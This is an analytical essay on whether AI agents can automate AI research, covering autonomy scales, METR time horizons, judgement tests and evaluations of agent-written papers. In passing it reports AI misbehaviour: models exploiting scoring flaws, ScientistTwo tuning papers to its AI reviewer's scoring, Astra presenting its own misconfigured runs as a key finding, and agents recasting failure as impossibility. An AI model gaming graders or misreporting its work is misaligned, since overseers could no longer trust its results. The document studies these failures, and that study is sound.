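| Rating | Role of AI | What it would mean in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The researcher does everything |
| 1 | Occasional convenience | AI looks up a command |
| 2 | Assistant | AI speeds up the coding, and the researcher reviews all of it |
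| 3 | Collaborator | AI writes large parts of the code, and the researcher makes the decisions and joins the parts |
| 4 | Leader | AI runs the comparison from a short request, and the researcher corrects and approves it |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI runs the comparison with little or no human involvement |

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper by a team that built a model for mathematics and web search, rates AI's role in different tasks on a similar scale. AI reached level 4 in running experiments and deploying the model, meaning it planned and carried out the work within goals set by people. In designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, AI was at level 2 and never rose above level 3, where people still approve the consequential decisions.

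In 2024, Owen's interviewees expected much the same division. They thought AI would automate writing prototypes, fixing bugs and monitoring runs more easily than planning research directions or interpreting results. The division has lasted through two years of rapid progress, but both sources rely on people's opinions of their own work, and Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective.

OpenAI has sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six categories. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026, and by August the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs. Very little of the output was high-level planning, but this is weak evidence that the agents can't plan, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

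### Degrees of autonomy

A system could rate 5 on a task and still depend on people to choose that task. Scales for whole projects therefore measure how much people intervene. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, the system chooses and runs experiments, but people set the question and the range of possible experiments. In the invented project, such a system could vary the number of duplicates but couldn't decide to investigate the cleaning program instead. A level 4 system could make that decision because it forms its own narrower questions within a broad field that people define. A level 5 system also identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods.

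None of these levels measures the quality of the research. A level 5 system could investigate worthless questions with complete independence.

The scales also give the same system different ratings. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024, generates ideas, runs experiments on them and writes papers. *A Survey of AI Scientists* counts it among the most advanced "fully autonomous" systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 because its results influence what it does next, though this feedback may be mechanical. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which also uses a scale from 0 to 4, puts it at level 2 because people still have to verify and accept its findings. The first two ratings are based on the steps the system completes, and the third on who judges the outcome. *Autonomous Research Agents* itself cautions that a system can automate research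 tasks without automating scientific judgement.

Policy partly determines who has the final say. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) argue in their December review, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, that people will remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. A company might keep a person in charge of approving results even if AI had become the better judge. The AI would then rank low on a scale that measures autonomy by human involvement, despite having the necessary ability.

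### Intern, automated researcher and superhuman researcher

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. The definition doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. It resembles the "automated research assistant" in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), whose formula for the agent's work is, in simplified notation:

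actions ~ π(· | goal, tools)

Here π is the agent's policy, or how it chooses actions, and the terms after the bar are its inputs. A person supplies the goal and takes back control when the agent finishes. To do research without human direction, an agent would have to set the goal itself.

OpenAI plans to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes this as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI intends humans to supervise the system, but it could still be autonomous, just as a researcher supervised by a professor may choose all of the experiments. OpenAI gives no test of success, so people could disagree in 2028 about whether it has met its goal.

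The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, is more demanding and more exact. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it by what the AI could do if placed in a leading present-day company. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match the research judgement that the whole human research staff would have if every member were as skilled as the best. Using 5%, it must also be able to do all of the company's coding.

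This definition is less demanding than the one in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which also required a SAR to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies. The earlier definition amounted to having 30 times as many of the company's best researchers, each working 30 times as fast, so forecasts that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

The current definition also compares AI working alone with people working alone, so it doesn't strictly support the AI Futures Project's conclusion that a SAR would make all human researchers obsolete. A company that would choose AI over its human staff might still get better results by keeping a few of them.

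A system could meet the first of these definitions but neither of the others. If someone asked it to train the two groups of models in the example, it might write all the code and correctly report scores of 31% and 24%. That would be good work for an intern, because a person would examine the result and might spot the anomaly, but it would not be enough for a system responsible for the whole project. Even an agent that completed the project unaided wouldn't be a SAR if the best human researchers would have chosen a much more valuable question. OpenAI's account of its own work fits the intern definition, because people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

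### Why automating most tasks does not automate the job

Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project's productivity. Some of their descriptions suggested that agents able to pass the engineering tests he showed them might automate half their working hours, but people would still have to do the planning.

Suppose a researcher spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and running experiments, and eight hours choosing experiments and interpreting results. If agents take over the 32 hours, the researcher can run up to five such projects at once, but choosing experiments and interpreting results for all five would fill the week. AI has automated 80% of the original work, yet every project still has to wait for the researcher. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort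 and become the important bottlenecks.

Limited computing power makes the choice of experiments matter even more. In the *AI Futures Model*, faster coding helps less and less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. If a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and one in five of those its researchers choose leads to an improvement, they find 20 improvements. An agent whose choices lead to an improvement one time in 20 finds only five, however fast it writes code.

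An agent working alone also has to complete every stage. If it handled each of the nine stages in the example correctly 95% of the time and never caught an earlier mistake, it would finish only about 63% of projects without an error (0.95^9 ≈ 0.63). Good researchers do better because they notice earlier mistakes, as the agent did with the archive. An agent's ability to catch its own errors may therefore matter more than a small gain in reliability at each stage.

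However, AI may not need to do every task that human researchers do. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need written memos if they can share findings in other ways, and that they might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research. AI could then automate the job without rating 5 on every task, but it would still need some way to choose what to try and to recognize what had worked.

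### Requirements that depend on the field

AI research requires dividing limited computing power among experiments and keeping large clusters of chips working. Owen's interviewees were unsure how easily AI could organize training across many machines, because models' training data leaves out many details of how to do this. Researchers also need to check that a higher score reflects a better model and not a flaw in the test.

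Mathematics needs no laboratory equipment, and a proof checker can establish that a formal argument is valid. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, or whether the theorem was worth proving. Mathematicians also invent definitions, whose usefulness may not be clear for years.

Laboratory scientists have to handle materials, calibrate instruments and keep samples free of contamination. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and a mistake can use up an irreplaceable sample. In computing, by contrast, *The Agentic Researcher* says its agents take a couple of minutes to set up and can then begin their first experiments. An agent that is poor at choosing experiments might compensate there by running many quick ones, but in a laboratory it could waste months.

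## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement?

In the previous section's hypothetical project, a program could check whether the agent's code ran, but not whether the loss of obscure facts was worth investigating. Developers can train models directly on work that a program can check. If that training also improves judgement about what to investigate, rapid progress in coding and mathematics is a good guide to when AI will conduct research. Otherwise, models could become excellent engineers and still need people to decide what they should work on.

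### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on checkable tasks is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To measure task length, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task.

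Models then attempt the same tasks. METR gives each model a scaffold with tools, runs it six times on every task and scores the results automatically. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

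A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of connected work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

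The people METR times are new to each project, like freelancers or recent hires, so someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and criteria for success. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. In follow-up research, it found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

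### From 50% to 80% reliability

A model that fails half the time is of limited use for work nobody will check. How much shorter the horizon is at 80% depends on how the model fails. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour of human work in a task. A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% then has a 0.5^(t/40) chance of completing a task of t hours. Setting that chance to 0.8 gives:

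t = 40 × log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 12.9 hours

At 99%, the horizon would be only 35 minutes.

METR's time horizons fall faster than constant risk predicts as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Constant risk would have given 44 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5's ratio also held for a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50%, that model's 80% horizon would be about seven hours instead of 13.

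The constant-risk formula goes wrong because tasks of the same length require different abilities. Some short tasks require something the model can't do at all, and some long ones consist entirely of things it does well. For a task four times as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR's curve predicts a 24% chance of success, while the constant-risk formula predicts 6%.

The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both approaches to mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The two gave similar rankings and horizons of roughly the same size. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

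### The November update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the leading models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, METR (2026) had disclosed that it had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

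On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. If that continued, models would go from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

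The growth has sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had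 given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

A doubling of the time horizon from one week to two could be a larger or smaller step than a doubling from one hour to two. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but increases steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

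### The S-curve alternative

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were also compatible with a slowdown. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then passes a point of fastest growth and levels off. They fitted such a curve to data for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and estimated that growth was fastest in June 2025.

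Later data contradict that curve. An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling when it is growing fastest. METR's estimates for the leading models of spring and summer 2025 ranged from about one and a half hours to two and a quarter, so a curve growing fastest then would level off at roughly three to four and a half hours. Even the lowest plausible value for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is higher than that.

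How Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain the mistake. They minimized errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimizes errors in the horizons' logarithms. Without logarithms, models with horizons of seconds or minutes barely affect the fit, so a few recent models largely determined the curve's shape. METR had rejected S-curves for a related reason. Before any slowdown is visible, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

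Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's ability is its base ability multiplied by its reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep the total growing, so what looks like a single exponential may be a series of separate inventions. In their fit, base ability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning was due to grow fastest in June 2026. The forecast followed METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

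The November update also counts against that forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then. But Ge and colleagues said that new breakthroughs could keep the growth going, and Astra's reported change of design might be one. Their model is therefore consistent with both a plateau and continued growth. To predict a plateau, they would need a separate reason to think the breakthroughs will stop. They presented their analysis as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue.

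### METR's tests of judgement

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it showed poor judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In a November summary, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

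The November update included tests aimed at judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to isolate an ability that matters, and its designer has to foresee how a model might get a high score without having that ability.

Press accounts of the results disagree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements are compatible if a design can just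 meet METR's minimum standard without being useful, but in that case Faisal's claim is too strong.

The rise from "clearly below" to "borderline" is the best sign so far that some gains carry over. The cause is unclear, because developers may also have trained the newer models on tasks that resemble research design. Two grades on a coarse scale are also too little data to calculate a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months for time horizons.

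In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has no equivalent of a proof checker, so a test like this has to use somebody's judgement as the standard, which may favour people with similar training. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a more specific part of research judgement, the ability to tell a better proposal from a worse one. Claude Opus 4.6 generated proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Only judgements they had made with strong confidence were kept, which left 92 pairs of proposals. A model is given each pair and has to pick the better proposal.

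Human researchers agree with the test's labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. The test had only 92 pairs, so the 95% interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%. The model probably did worse than people and may have done no better than guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. Researchers in a small field may share the same preferences, and a model that recognized a good but unfashionable idea would lose a point for it. This weakens the evidence against the models, but it isn't evidence that their judgement is good. A model wrote all the proposals, so the test doesn't show how well models would choose among people's best ideas.

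### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Most research jobs combine judgement with routine work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI handled this combination in tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch judged the work by the standard it would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and Astra shared first place, each meeting an average of 65% of the items on the marking schemes. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

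The remaining 35% may be much harder than the first 65%, because models can collect points for the easier items. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment to evaluate other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This work could have passed an automatic check that the code had run and the percentages were correct. The error was in the interpretation, like mistaking a difference between two archives for an effect of duplicate pages. Models also suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

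Judgement was also a problem in design. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

Models have improved, though. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed all of his tasks. Epoch has since removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered also keeps the average score down, so comparing averages over time could understate the improvement.

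In a newer round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Epoch's test covers a small number of tasks at one organization. OpenAI published broader data on 18 November about the work its researchers hand over to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

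| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This doesn't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgement, because a program can test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, while someone monitoring a training run may have to decide whether an odd reading matters. The gap may be because new code has to fit into a large existing system, much of which the agent doesn't know, whereas monitoring is more repetitive. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the weakness as one in core software engineering.

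Agents at OpenAI therefore fall short on some checkable work as well as on judgement. METR's tasks include all the context a newcomer needs, unlike much of the work inside a company.

The figures allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two bands, with midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. Both are far shorter than a working week, but the horizon doubled about every five months, almost as fast as in METR's tests.

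At 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is almost no growth. These figures are less certain because they come from extending the curves far below the shortest band, but they fit Narayanan's finding that accuracy had improved much more than reliability. Agents may be learning to do longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

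### Do benchmarks overstate real horizons?

Ramez Naam thinks figures like these undermine the forecasts of rapid progress. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the horizons that benchmarks imply with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates the benchmark horizons from the models' ECI scores, using the relationship between ECI and METR's results. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's.

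The ratios are larger still when Naam uses his reconstruction of the leading edge of AI on 1 September, which he puts at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he blames the gap on the choice of tasks that are easy to score.

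Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. The first is that ECI may not be the best measure. Converting one score into another adds error, and the models' actual horizons on METR's tasks might be shorter than he estimates. But the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to explain the whole gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, in which case OpenAI's and Google's data would be weak evidence of what the best models can do. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Such a lead could explain some of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares matching models.

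The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging to Naam's figures, especially his comparison at 80% success. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, for example because the necessary data doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it could never reach 80%, however short the tasks or capable the agent. The effect on a 50% threshold is much smaller. With 15% of tasks impossible, the agent would need to complete only 59% of the others.

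A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times the two and a quarter hours from OpenAI's data, both at 50% success. Part of that gap may arise because METR times newcomers, whereas OpenAI's task estimates may assume someone who already knows the code. If newcomers needed four times as long, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 4.5. Researchers stepping in may also contribute, since they may do so because they have changed their minds or can finish the work faster themselves, even when the agent would have succeeded eventually.

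A substantial gap probably remains after these corrections. Naam is right that a horizon of a working week doesn't mean a model can do a researcher's job for a week, but METR never claimed it did. His criticism applies better to forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of real research work. How much the gap affects those forecasts depends on whether the real horizon keeps growing. If it doubles every five months, an 18-fold gap delays a forecast by less than two years, but if the 80% horizon has hardly grown, unsupervised work could be much further away.

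### Judging proposals by their results

Better data from the companies would settle part of this dispute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each give outside evaluators a random sample of delegated tasks, including short ones. The evaluators would remove the impossible tasks, have both newcomers and staff who know the code attempt some of the rest, and rerun the same tasks with each new model. This would show whether reliability is improving and how much of the gap comes from how each side measures time.

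Testing judgement requires finding out which choices led to good research. An experiment could start with several hundred proposals, some from people and some from models. Experienced researchers and several generations of models would rank them. A randomly chosen set would then go ahead, including some that everyone had ranked low, to show which good ideas the rankings had missed. Agents could do much of the engineering, making the experiment far cheaper than two years ago. Reviewers who didn't know the rankings would judge the results, and again a year later, when it would be clearer which findings other researchers had used.

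Developers would have to avoid training the models on similar rankings, or the experiment would measure that training instead of what carries over from checkable tasks. It would also need many more comparisons than the 92 pairs in TASTE. With 400 pairs, the margin of error would be about five percentage points instead of ten. If models with longer time horizons chose more of the proposals that later proved useful, forecasters would have good reason to treat progress on checkable tasks as a sign of progress in research judgement. If horizons grew tenfold and the models' choices did not improve, people would still have to choose the projects, even if agents could carry out all of them.

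## Can agents complete an AI research project?

Choosing between proposals, as models do in TASTE, is only one part of a research project. A project also includes the experiments, the changes of plan and the final report, and no program can score all of that. Evaluators have therefore submitted agents' papers to peer review, asked researchers to grade agents' work on questions those researchers had just answered themselves, and tested whether agents can find a method that people had already discovered. Agents have written papers that satisfied some reviewers, but they have failed the other two kinds of test so far.

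### Peer review

The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's paper-writing system, produced the first fully AI-written paper to score above the acceptance threshold in peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. It lists research ideas within a field the user names, then searches published papers and drops any ideas that are too close to existing work. At each stage of an experiment, it tries several versions of the code and starts the next stage from the best one, and it writes the paper once the experiments are done.

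The team sent three of these papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell short. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw its papers whatever the outcome, but the organizers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring one.

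The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three average papers would have been accepted. The workshop also specialized in interesting negative results, which suits a system whose ideas often fail.

People on the team had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. As they point out, the system would have written the same three papers without this selection, but it would also have written weaker ones, at greater cost, and those would have counted towards its success rate. The team judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The system's common failures included naive ideas, code that didn't implement the idea correctly, and inaccurate citations.

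Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, even when humans wrote it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Agents can also write papers cheaply, so a developer could submit many and report only the acceptances.

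### Papers written for AI reviewers

ScientistTwo, a newer system from Google, has a much better record, but AI reviewers did most of the judging. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*, 2026) gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading conferences. For each problem, it had to improve on the human researchers' method.

ScientistTwo lists the weaknesses of the existing method, ranks its own ideas by novelty and tries the top ones on a small part of the data before running full tests. When an idea works, the system removes its components one at a time to see which ones matter (an ablation study). It then drafts a paper and sends it to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. If ScholarPeer scores the paper below 8 out of 10, ScientistTwo runs more experiments to answer the criticism and revises the paper, up to a fixed number of rounds.

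The system beat the human method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the resulting papers, but that figure means little because ScientistTwo had revised them to pass ScholarPeer's review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, another AI reviewer that was not used in the revisions, accepted 72.1% of them, slightly less than the 76.3% it accepted from a set of human papers published at NeurIPS.

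On 49 of the papers, the first round of revision raised both reviewers' acceptance rates. The second round raised ScholarPeer's from 79.6% to 93.9% but lowered the Stanford reviewer's from 73.5% to 69.4%. In that round, the system was probably adapting to ScholarPeer's scoring more than learning to do better research.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts later rejected. Yamada and colleagues found that their AI reviewer predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, but both scored only about 66% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

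ScientistTwo shows that agents can often improve a published method when people supply the problem, working code and measures of success. It provides much less evidence about whether agents can succeed without these.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test, called a shadow evaluation, that requires more than a plausible-looking paper. An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then grade the result as they would a conference submission.

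The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about how the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differs from the data such a model was built to handle.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and a separate budget for GPUs, the chips that run AI experiments. It had full access to the web, could start helper agents and could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The authors gave these scores:

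| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

Twelve of the project's collaborators had made predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better.

They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers fixed.

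The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with. The personas agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor discovery that interested the graders.

### How the agents failed

The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The tables agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents relied heavily on artificial or hand-picked data.

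The agents also responded to criticism without creativity, mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The scaffold's reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The personas paper ended up with a 40-line passage of qualifications, which the reviewing agent described as arguing with "hypothetical reviewers".

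The agents backtracked only in small ways, whereas a human researcher might have dropped the whole approach and started again. The tables agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that the goal was impossible.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from people but can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

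Over several days, the agents lost track of their instructions, which the researchers call instruction drift. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### How far the result can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that its core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias can't explain the unspent budgets or the extra page, and the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the human graders.

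The design may have caused one of the failures. Agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they hadn't found an answer. That may have encouraged the tables agent to turn its own failure into a claim that success was impossible. The collaborators disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became locked into early conclusions.

A larger test had a similar result. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. A paper that missed only one condition also counted as a failure, so the result doesn't show how close the agents came.

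### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a measurement instead of a human grader. Agents had to invent a training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that fails its tests may score 0, which doesn't show which line was wrong. SDPO also uses feedback such as an error message. If the message reports a division by zero, the same model can reassess its program with that message in its context and give the faulty line a lower probability. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes this better prediction without the message. SDPO is a form of self-distillation, the approach that might also allow models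 to learn on the job.

Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to running one chip for about four months. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training significantly slower. Giving a slower method extra time makes a comparison unfair, because the competing method could have used that time too.

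Epoch therefore compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task's rules. On this fairer comparison, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, down from 35%. Even that small gain seems to have come from earlier methods Sol already knew.

Newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, but they still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 didn't match the paper's result even when Epoch gave it the text.

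A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the failures. These results also qualify the finding that agents can do the engineering, because getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a method to work as well as it did for its inventors. Fable 5.1 made much the same mistake as the agents in the shadow evaluations, which dropped good hypotheses after weak tests, but in its case the method was already known to work.

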